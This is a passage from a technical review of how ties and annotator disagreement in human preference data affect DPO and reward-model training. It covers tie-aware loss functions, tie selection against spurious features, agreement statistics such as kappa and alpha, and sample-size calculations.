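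The theory requires the average label to equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 80%, for example, annotators could choose the first response 60% of the time, declare a tie 40% of the time and never choose the second. Annotators with a threshold do not meet this condition. In the worked example, 73% would choose the better response if they followed their leanings, but the average label is 0.68. The proof shows that soft labels are less noisy than coin flips, but not whether ½ is the right target for a tie.

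### DPO with a tie probability

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO. They keep DPO's definition of the gap $d$ and add a flag to each pair to mark it as a win or a tie. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. For DPO-RK, which uses Rao-Kupper, it is

$$L_{\text{win}} = -\log\sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(d - \alpha) - \log\sigma(-d - \alpha) - \log(\nu^2 - 1).$$

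For DPO-D, which uses Davidson, it is

$$L_{\text{win}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-d} + 2\eta\,e^{-d/2}\right), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = L_{\text{win}} + \frac{d}{2} - \log 2\eta.$$

The order of the responses in a tied pair does not matter, because swapping them changes the sign of $d$ but not the value of $L_{\text{tie}}$.

The gradient has the same form in every case. The reference model is frozen, so

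$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,s(d)\,\beta\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

and only the push $s(d)$ differs. A positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it. In ordinary DPO the push is $\sigma(-d)$. In DPO-RK it is

$$s_{\text{win}} = \sigma(\alpha - d), \qquad s_{\text{tie}} = \sigma(\alpha - d) - \sigma(\alpha + d),$$

and in DPO-D

$$s_{\text{win}} = \frac{e^{-d} + \eta\,e^{-d/2}}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\eta\,e^{-d/2}}, \qquad s_{\text{tie}} = s_{\text{win}} - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

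The table uses $\nu = 3$ and $\eta = 1$, the values in the paper's experiments.

| Recorded outcome and loss | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Win, DPO-RK | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Win, DPO-D | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Tie, soft label | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| Tie, DPO-RK | 0 | −0.37 | −0.85 |
| Tie, DPO-D | 0 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

If developers force a winner, a tie gets the push in the top row, which widens the gap. All three tie losses narrow the gap, DPO-RK most strongly. But DPO-RK also pushes harder on wins, because a response must beat the threshold to win. The best-fitting gap depends on the balance between these pushes, which varies with how the model treats ties. For a pair with one recorded win and one recorded tie, the best-fitting gap is 1.10 with a soft label, 1.27 with DPO-RK and 2.20 with DPO-D.

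### Translation and summarization

To test these losses, Chen and colleagues used automatic scores to label pairs as ties. For translation, the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ-mt produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English.

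For summaries of Reddit posts, they used an existing dataset of human comparisons in which every pair has a winner. They trained a DPO model on the whole dataset and then, for each post, relabelled the pair with the smallest gap under that model as tied. This changed the labels of about 14,000 pairs, or 15% of the total.

Ordinary DPO did worse when the tied pairs were added with a winner assigned to each. The resulting models stayed closer to the reference model in Kullback-Leibler divergence, but at nearly every divergence they performed worse than models trained on clear pairs alone. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on clear and tied pairs together, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, and their models stayed closer to the reference model.

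The theory predicts this smaller movement. If people choose each response in a tied pair half the time, the ideal DPO model keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities the same as in the reference model. Each tie therefore limits how far training moves the model from the reference. This is useful when the reference model is good at things the comparisons do not cover, but it is a different benefit from better translations, and the best task scores barely changed.

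The largest effect was on how the models treated new pairs. In the Rao-Kupper model with $\nu = 3$, a tie is the most likely outcome when the gap is below 0.85 in either direction. Chen and colleagues used this rule with $\beta = 0.1$ to classify held-out translation pairs as clear or tied.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Gap on tied pairs, mean ± standard deviation |
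|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear pairs and forced ties | 72% | 62% | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear pairs and ties | 75% | 72% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

A model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1, although the two translations in each pair had almost the same score. Nothing in its training data showed that some differences are unimportant, so it learned to treat nearly every difference as decisive.

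In these experiments, BLEURT both created the translation ties and graded the finished translations, and a reward model graded the summaries, so no person judged whether the tied pairs were really equal. Half of the translation pairs were ties by design, which may be far more than in a dataset of human comparisons. The experiments show that the tie-aware losses can use ties supplied by a metric, but human ties may also include conflict, inattention or ignorance.

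Liu, Ge and Zhu could not find enough human data with recorded ties, so they had open-source language models label ties in an existing dataset. Fine-tuning with the Rao-Kupper model then consistently beat fine-tuning with Bradley-Terry. The evaluation is weak evidence about human ties, because an AI judge may declare ties for different reasons than a person would.

### Choosing ties that correct a bad habit

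A model trained on preference data can learn to rely on a feature that merely correlates with quality. If the better recipes in the data also tend to be longer, a model trained with DPO may learn to favour length itself. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically and proposes ties as a remedy. A useful tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in the misleading feature, such as the same recipe with and without padding. Training on such pairs teaches the model not to rely on that feature.

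Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* why more ordinary data cannot solve the problem of misleading features. A misleading feature can predict the winner directly, or it can be correlated with a real merit and receive part of the credit for it. Both relationships exist in the population the data come from, so a larger sample reproduces them. Tied pairs have neither, because the two responses do not differ in merit and each is equally likely to be recorded as the winner.

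The paper then asks which ties to use when there is only room for some. Let $m$ be the gap that the trained model gives to a tied pair. With both orders weighted equally, the tie has the loss

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is the loss for a soft label of 0.5. Its slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$. If the model already gives both responses the same reward, the slope is zero and the tie teaches nothing. If the model strongly prefers one of them, the tie pushes hard against that preference.

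A strong push does not guarantee an improvement, because it may point in an unhelpful direction once the rest of the model adjusts. Some ties even increase the reliance on misleading features. The authors derive a score that takes this into account, but computing it requires the curvature of the training loss, which is expensive to estimate for a large model. They therefore prove a simpler rule for log-linear models, in which a response's log probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. If the differences in misleading features follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

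$$m\,\tanh(m/2).$$

Under this formula, a tie with a gap of 3 is worth about six times as much as one with a gap of 1. The best rule that uses only the gaps is to choose the ties where the gap is largest in either direction. The result holds for small changes to the model, so the authors tested it at normal training strength. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with DPO on the ordinary comparisons.
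2. Compute its gap on every candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest gaps.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the comparisons and the selected ties.

The researchers ran two experiments with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. In one, the model recommended one of two hotels. Which hotel was better depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other fields, such as the age of the building, also tended to favour the better hotel in the training data. In the test data, those seven fields favoured the worse hotel. To make a tie, the researchers took a winning hotel's profile and replaced those seven fields with another's. In the other experiment, the safer response always won and usually contained more copies of an emoji. The test data reversed the emoji pattern, and a tie paired a safe response with the same text without emojis.

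| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The figures are accuracies on the reversed test data. On hotels, 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the selection approached the whole pool, where every method uses the same ties.

In both tasks the researchers knew which features were misleading and could change them without affecting quality. The paper does not address how to make reliable ties for natural text, or how many to use. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the earlier paper, worried that developers can only check whether two responses *look* equally good after careful inspection, not whether they are equally good. The post's authors agreed that tie training cannot go beyond the best available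 judgment, but argued that it still reduces reliance on features that fool only a hasty judge.

Applying the rule to ties from human annotators carries a further risk, because a tie may be the annotator's mistake. In the earlier example, an annotator skimmed two otherwise identical recipes and called them equal, although one used a tablespoon of salt and the other a teaspoon. A good model would correctly put a large gap between them. Selecting ties by the size of the gap would rank this mistake near the top, along with the ties that expose the model's faults. Someone should recheck the selected ties before training on them.

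The analysis also changes how to read the summarization experiment of Chen and colleagues. They used the pairs with the smallest gaps under a trained model as ties, and such a model is expected to learn the least from those pairs. Ties declared by people might have had a larger effect, good or bad.

### A video reward model and a study of world models

Ties are also used outside text. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for generated video with the Rao-Kupper formula and $\nu = 5$, so that two equal videos tie two thirds of the time. The researchers derived the ties from ratings by professional annotators, who scored each video from 1 to 3 on motion, visual quality and how well it matched the prompt. They combined these scores into a weighted total from 5 to 15 and recorded a tie when two totals differed by at most 1.

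On a benchmark of video pairs, the model agreed with 72.2% of human labels with ties included and 86.6% with ties excluded. VideoAlign, the strongest earlier model in the comparison that works on ordinary pixels, reached 61.3% and 73.6%. It is unclear how much the treatment of ties contributed to this difference, because the paper reports no test that removes only the tie term. The two models also differ in architecture and data, and the tie loss comes from the work that introduced VideoAlign.

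One of its tests is relevant to the practice of keeping only clear pairs. The training data included pairs of real and generated videos in which the real one always won. Cheng and colleagues report that the model learned to tell them apart by superficial artefacts and became worse at judging close pairs. When they capped the gap on easy pairs at the average gap on harder ones, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 72.2%.

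*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) found that ties hardly mattered when comparisons were used to train world models, which predict what happens next in an environment. A program compared pairs of predictions for a maze, a sliding-tile puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and marked the one closer to the truth as preferred. When both had exactly the same error, the researchers either dropped the pair or gave it a soft label of 0.5.

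With 10,000 labels and five runs per setting, neither choice was consistently better. On Sokoban, for example, including ties reduced the error of the basic method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of the full method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most differences were within the 95% confidence intervals. The program declared a tie only when the errors matched exactly, so none of the ties came from overlooking a difference or feeling torn, as a person's might. The study shows that soft labels do not always improve results, but it does not cover the noisy judgments for which thresholds matter most.

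### Is it right to discard similar pairs?

For Llama 3, Meta's developers discarded the pairs in which annotators had marked one response as only slightly or marginally better. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the developers treated the two stronger levels of preference as the same. Qwen2's developers achieved a similar result with a reward model. According to their report, which Chen and colleagues quote, they sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only those that the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

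The translation and summarization results support discarding close pairs when the alternative is ordinary DPO with an arbitrary winner for each pair. Discarding is also reasonable when annotators had no view, since their answers then give no information about the responses. It does little harm when clear pairs are plentiful and the ties are like those in the world-model study.

But the discarded Llama 3 pairs were weak preferences, which still indicate a direction. Discarding them works like raising the threshold in the Rao-Kupper model. If the annotators' cut-off were 2.20, twice as high as in the worked example, a model fitted only to the decisive answers would estimate a true gap of 1 as 1.78, and the estimate would approach 2 at a very high cut-off. This distortion arises when developers select pairs by each annotator's answer. Selecting them by an independent estimate of the gap would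 not distort the choice rates on the remaining pairs, although the model would still have no close pairs to train on.

The evidence for keeping ties is strongest on calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often people would agree with it. Models trained with DPO on only clear pairs were far too confident about close ones, and the tie-aware losses largely corrected this without hurting task scores. Keeping ties also greatly reduced reliance on misleading features, but researchers showed this with ties constructed for the purpose. None of these studies both trained a language model on ties that people had declared and compared all five treatments.

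Until someone does, the safest policy is for developers to record ties whether or not they train on them. They can drop a recorded tie later, give it a soft label or use it to fit $\nu$, but they cannot recover a tie from a forced choice. They can also train on the same prompts with and without the ties and test the resulting models on both tied and clear held-out pairs, because a test set of only clear pairs would favor the overconfident model.

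## How often annotators agree with one another

Developers can find out how many pairs in a dataset are unclear by giving the same pairs to two people and counting how often their answers match. When choosing between two responses, two people usually agree on 60% to 80% of pairs, compared with 50% if they guessed. Published rates are hard to compare because they depend on who judged, which answers they could give and which pairs the researchers left out.

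### The early datasets

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four text samples. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

A later OpenAI project took more care with its labelers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough, and drew 10 to 20% of each person's questions from a shared pool. The labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and the researchers 73%, so careless contractors were not the main cause of disagreement. The difficulty of the comparison mattered more. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest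 comparisons, between two samples from the same trained model, and on about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. When they discussed the comparisons first, they agreed about 95% of the time, but their answers were no longer independent.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

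*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers themselves, on about 320 test comparisons. The team let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and selected them for their writing rather than for how often they agreed with anyone. The researchers suspected that these comparisons were unusually hard, since their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

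Part of the disagreement may come from asking about several qualities at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer. When a single question covered both, agreement fell to 61.7%, perhaps because annotators also had to decide how much weight to give each.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

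$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $A_e$ is the rate two annotators would reach if each gave their usual mix of answers without looking at the items. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In a forced choice between two responses in random order, $A_e$ is about one half, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26 and 73% gives 0.46. With four equally popular options, $A_e$ is one quarter, so the 60% agreement among Ziegler and colleagues gives a kappa of 0.47, about the same as 73% agreement with two options.

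For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two students per pair. The students chose the first response 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%. By chance they would agree on $0.43^2 + 0.37^2 + 0.20^2 = 36\%$ of pairs. They agreed on 59%, which gives a kappa of 0.36. The paper reports 0.40 because it uses a weighted kappa, which treats two students choosing opposite responses as a worse disagreement than one choosing a response and the other choosing neither.

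Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two answers. For the students, alpha is 0.40 if only the direction of a preference counts, and 0.44 if its strength counts too.

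Correcting for chance can mislead when annotators give the same answer to nearly every item. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether each of 400 stated preferences still held in a new situation, and both answered yes every time. Their expected agreement was also 100%, so kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). If two annotators each call 95% of responses harmless and agree on 91% of all responses, kappa is only 0.05. A safety label can therefore have high raw agreement even if the annotators hardly ever agree on which responses are harmful.

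Measured agreement also depends on whether each annotator is compared with another individual or with a group average. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants one at a time. The alpha of 0.32 measures agreement between each person's ratings and the average of the others' ratings. Averages are less noisy than individual ratings, so two individuals would probably agree less.

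### The newer datasets

Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of responses in MultiPref. According to *ResponseRank*, the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. It also reports that about 26% of the annotators' answers in a length-filtered version were ties. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs.

In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators per pair scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and researchers infer a preference from the difference between the scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed weighted kappas for both datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the full HelpSteer2 annotations from its creators because the public release leaves out samples with high disagreement. Such filtering can greatly increase measured agreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the most contested 13%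 of their pairs, weighted kappa for direction and strength together rose from 0.43 to 0.72.

Two other studies let annotators declare ties. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained in-house annotators with annotators hired from the public on 209 pairs. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two language-processing researchers ranked AI-written research proposals on five criteria.

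| Source and task | Annotators compared | Answers allowed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment and summaries | Researchers | Best of four | 60% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Labelers | Nine-point scale; indifferent answers excluded | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | Contractors | Ranking of four to nine | 72.6% |
| Anthropic, dialogue | Researchers and crowdworkers | First or second; weakest preferences excluded | about 63% |
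| *Safe RLHF*, one question on helpfulness and safety | Crowdworkers | A choice between responses | 61.7% |
| Jha, MultiPref | Two experts | Five-point scale with ties | 49.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | Five-point scale with ties | Weighted κ 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators | Separate scores from 1 to 5 | Weighted κ 0.39 |
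| Dsouza and Kovatchev, dialogue | Students | First, second or neither | 59%; weighted κ 0.40 |
| Yan and colleagues, mixed prompts | In-house and outside annotators | Better, same or worse | 70% |
| Ma and colleagues, research proposals | Two researchers | Ranking with ties | 44% |
| *HumanAgencyBench*, assistant responses | Each person and the average of the others | Single ratings | α 0.32 |

### How the answer options change the figure

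The two researchers in the study by Ma and colleagues seldom contradicted each other, even though their 44% agreement is lower than guessing between two options would give. Across 150 comparisons, they favored opposite proposals in only 10%, and in the other 46% one declared a tie while the other picked a winner. One researcher declared ties in 30 to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and the other in at most 17%. On clarity, they agreed only 20% of the time but never favored opposite proposals. They mostly disagreed about how large a difference had to be to justify picking a winner. The study covered only ten topics, so the 95% interval for the 44% runs from 30% to 58%.

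In the better/same/worse test by Yan and colleagues, 70% of answers matched and 4.5% were opposite. When they considered only better and worse judgments, 77% matched and 6.5% were opposite. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs that one group called the same, so when both groups picked a winner, they agreed about 92% of the time.

The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and opposite answers on 19%. On the remaining 22%, only one of them chose "neither". Since "neither" made up 20% of all answers, both students must have chosen it on about 9% of pairs and picked the same winner on about 50%. These judgments give four different agreement rates, depending on how ties are treated.

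| Treatment of "neither" | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Count it as an answer like any other | 59% |
| Replace it with a coin flip | 66% |
| Leave out pairs where either student chose it | 72% |
| Count only opposite choices as disagreement | 81% |

The 72% figure is based on the same counting rule that Stiennon and colleagues used, and they also report 72%. The coin-flip rate is close to Anthropic's 63% on data from the same source, although the annotators were different. Much of the variation between published figures may therefore come from the counting rule. Researchers can publish how often each combination of answers occurred so that readers can compute any of these rates.

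In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether responses were acceptable, without comparing them. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, and three people accepted or rejected each one. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. The paper presents this as evidence that choosing a single winner discards responses that people also consider valid. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have produced more than one majority-accepted response on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure alone therefore does not show that people agreed about which responses were acceptable, though their written reasons suggest that they were not answering at random.

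### What 63% agreement can mean

An agreement rate does not reveal how many pairs are near-indifferent. Suppose that two annotators judge a pair independently and each picks the first response with probability $p$. They agree if both pick the first or both pick the second:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If all pairs are equally hard, one can solve this for the chance of picking the more popular response:

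$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

For $A = 0.63$ this gives $p \approx 0.755$, so the typical pair would differ by almost exactly one just-noticeable difference. But the same rate can also come from a mixture of perfectly clear pairs and coin flips. If a share $c$ of pairs is clear, then

$$c + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c) = 0.63,$$

and $c = 0.26$. In that case 26% of pairs are clear and 74% are pure guesswork.

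The two cases imply different limits on a reward model's test accuracy. When each prediction is checked against a single new label, a model does best by always picking the response that most annotators prefer. It would then be right 75.5% of the time if all pairs were equally hard, and 63% of the time in the mixture.

These are the two extremes. Let $\delta = |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ be a pair's distance from an even split. Averaging over pairs gives

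$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2], \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathbb{E}[\delta].$$

Since $\delta$ is between 0 and ½, the best possible accuracy is between $A$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \sqrt{2A-1})$. With 73% agreement, that range is 73% to 84%. A reward model that matches 72% of held-out labels could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 12 points below the best possible accuracy.

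Collecting a third label per pair does not show how difficulty is spread across the pairs, because the chance that three annotators all agree is $(3A-1)/2$ however it is spread. A fourth label does help. With 63% agreement, four annotators would split two against two on 21% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on 28% in the mixture.

Stiennon and colleagues report a result that amounts to such a test. On pairs with enough shared labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers did so 77% of the time. The formula predicts a rise to 78% if all pairs were equally hard, and no rise if the pairs were a mixture of clear cases and coin flips. The gain suggests that many of the disagreements were on pairs where people had a moderate shared preference. This is only one comparison, and it treats researchers and labelers as interchangeable.

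Two labels per pair are also too few to identify which pairs are unclear. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study also rated each response separately, and how much they disagreed on a pair under one method correlated at only 0.2 with how much they disagreed under the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task format than on the pair. But in the mixture of 26% clear pairs and 74% coin flips, repeating the same forced-choice task with two new annotators would also give a correlation of about 0.2, even though the same pairs were unclear both times.

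### Annotators who are not interchangeable

The formula assumes that annotators are *independent*, so that once $p$ is known, one person's answer on a pair does not help predict the other's, and *exchangeable*, so that $p$ is the same whoever judges. Anthropic's figure does not clearly meet the second condition, because it compares researchers with crowdworkers. If each group had firm views and the two groups differed on 37% of pairs, a model could in principle predict every crowdworker's label. The range from 63% to 75.5% is therefore not a measured limit for that dataset. Anthropic's reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did.

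Jha tested how much the choice of annotators matters in MultiPref. In 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups gave different answers in 23.6% of these comparisons and named opposite winners in 9.2%. Chance could produce the 9.2% even if experts and crowdworkers judged alike. If four interchangeable annotators chose between two responses and any two agreed 70% of the time, then whenever both pairs of annotators agreed internally, the pairs would name opposite winners just as often.

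Three AI judges all agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. This is a stronger sign of a real difference between the two groups, because the judges should have agreed with both equally if the groups had the same tastes and the same noise. Jha could not establish the reason for the gap.

The six models in the dataset ranked in the same order under expert and crowdworker labels. Averaging cancels many individual disagreements, but Jha estimates that switching between experts and crowdworkers would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time. Reward models learn from individual pairs, so a stable leaderboard is weak evidence of the quality of their training data.

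Annotators' errors are not independent when the same feature misleads them. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check facts thoroughly, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Two annotators impressed by the same invented link will agree, which raises both the agreement rate and the apparent accuracy ceiling. That ceiling applies to how well a model can predict annotators' choices, not to how good its own judgments can be.

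The ceiling also applies only to a model that isn't told who is judging. If 60 people in 100 always want a short recipe and 40 always want a detailed one, two people picked at random agree about 52% of the time, yet a model given each person's preference could predict every choice.

### Pairs on which preferences diverge

Zhang and colleagues selected pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators disagreed about the better response, leaving out those where everyone answered with a tie or a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

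The larger group is weaker evidence of divided opinion than it may appear. Even if four independent annotators each picked the more popular response 90% of the time, at least one would dissent on 34% of pairs. The smaller group is harder to attribute to chance, because it requires strong preferences in both directions.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair, and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6.

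| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotation errors. The table fits that conclusion, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. If someone hardly cares about length and guesses between a short and a long answer, the pair will still look like a disagreement about length. Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again would help distinguish preferences from guesses.

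They then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley-Terry model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was 0.66. The model scored diverging pairs much like the pairs people agreed on. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the model less confident overall, but it still scored these two kinds of pairs similarly.

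The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap could identify diverging pairs, those on which annotators had strong opposing preferences. They used the AUROC, here the probability that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more contested than a random agreed one. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A small reward gap is therefore not a reliable sign that people disagree. This may be because the two responses in a diverging pair differ in conspicuous features such as length, which often predict the winner elsewhere in the data.

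As an alternative, they trained a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, much as Thurstone gave each item its own dispersion. It learns from all the labels, with one threshold between a tie and a slight preference and another between a slight and a significant one. It predicted individual labels as accurately as Bradley-Terry did, at 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Its AUROC for detecting contested pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but not good enough to replace multiple labels where the distinction matters.

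AI judges had the same difficulty. With one common judging prompt, they picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged and on 73% of pairs with high agreement. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive examples from general benchmarks, because a model can otherwise lose points for asking what an unclear request means. Removing them from training data, however, would discard evidence that users want different things. Combining the judgments of two groups with different tastes can produce cyclic preferences that no member of either group holds.

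### How many judgments a near-tie needs

Detecting a slight preference in one pair takes far more labels than a dataset collects. Even with the 400 judgments that put a 55% preference two standard errors ahead of an even split, a standard test would detect it only about half the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is the test's *power*. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives the number of judgments needed for a chosen power:

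$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, $1-\beta$ is the power, and a standard normal variable falls below $z_q$ with probability $q$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With $p = 0.55$, the formula gives $7.85 / 0.01 = 785$ judgments. Using the slightly smaller variance at 55% gives 783.

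| True preference | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 75% | 31 | 42 |

The paper applies the formula to comparisons between models, where each judgment usually concerns a different prompt. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, six had win rates within 10 percentage points of an even split. The median pair among those six would need about 500 votes for 90% power. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the models' code, 27 of 66 model pairs were this close, but some of those had as few as ten decisive votes, which is too few to estimate a win rate well.

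These counts leave out ties, which were more common between closely matched models. The median tie rate on Chatbot Arena was 11% across the 34 model pairs and 21% among the closest pairs. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between draws and rating differences in their larger datasets, so the pattern may not hold in general.

The counts also assume that judgments are independent. If all the answers in a sample share even a slight common influence, more data may not help. The paper calculates that a correlation of 0.0001 between judgments would raise the number needed to detect a 55% preference at 90% power from 1,051 to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of judgments would be enough. The paper found almost no such correlation on Chatbot Arena, where nearly every vote on a given pair of models came from a different prompt. Repeated judgments of a single pair of responses are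 more vulnerable to correlation, for example if every annotator sees the same response on the left.

Developers building a training set rarely need to settle a single near-tie. Instead of collecting 785 judgments on one pair, they could collect four on each of 196 pairs. They could then estimate the share of two-against-two splits to within about 6 percentage points, which is just enough to begin to distinguish a dataset of moderate preferences from one that mixes clear preferences with pairs where annotators are equally likely to choose either option.

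## How often annotators agree with themselves

Agreement between annotators does not show whether those who disagree have different tastes or are guessing. Asking each annotator the same question again helps distinguish the two, because someone who guesses between two options will match their own earlier answer only half the time.

Suppose annotator $i$ picks the first response in a pair with probability $p_i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average across annotators. If all answers are independent, the retest agreement $R$ and the agreement $A$ between two different annotators are

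$$R = \mathbb{E}_i\left[p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\right], \qquad A = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R - A = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

so the difference between the two rates measures how much people differ from one another. In the earlier example of a firm 60/40 split over short and detailed recipes, $A$ is 52% but $R$ is 100%. If everyone instead picks the short recipe 60% of the time, both rates are 52%.

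This comparison works only if both rates come from the same pairs and the same answer options. It can also mislead if annotators remember their first answer, which raises $R$, or if they always choose the response on the left, which looks like perfect consistency unless the responses swap sides when the pair is repeated. We can't tell from a low $R$ alone what caused it, and the same is true of a tie.

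### Repeated choices between gambles

For more than 70 years, economists have asked people to make the same choices more than once, mostly between gambles. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked subjects the same 100 pairwise questions on two occasions and used the answers to compare theories of choice under risk.

One useful benchmark is *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024), which showed 155 people the same pairs of small gambles four times in one session. The analysis left out pairs in which one gamble was plainly worse, along with anyone who often chose the worse gamble in those pairs. On the remaining 47 pairs, people made the same choice 80.7% of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard, this would mean that people picked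 their usual option 89% of the time. In a similar experiment by Hey in 2001, 89.8% of choices matched between successive rounds.

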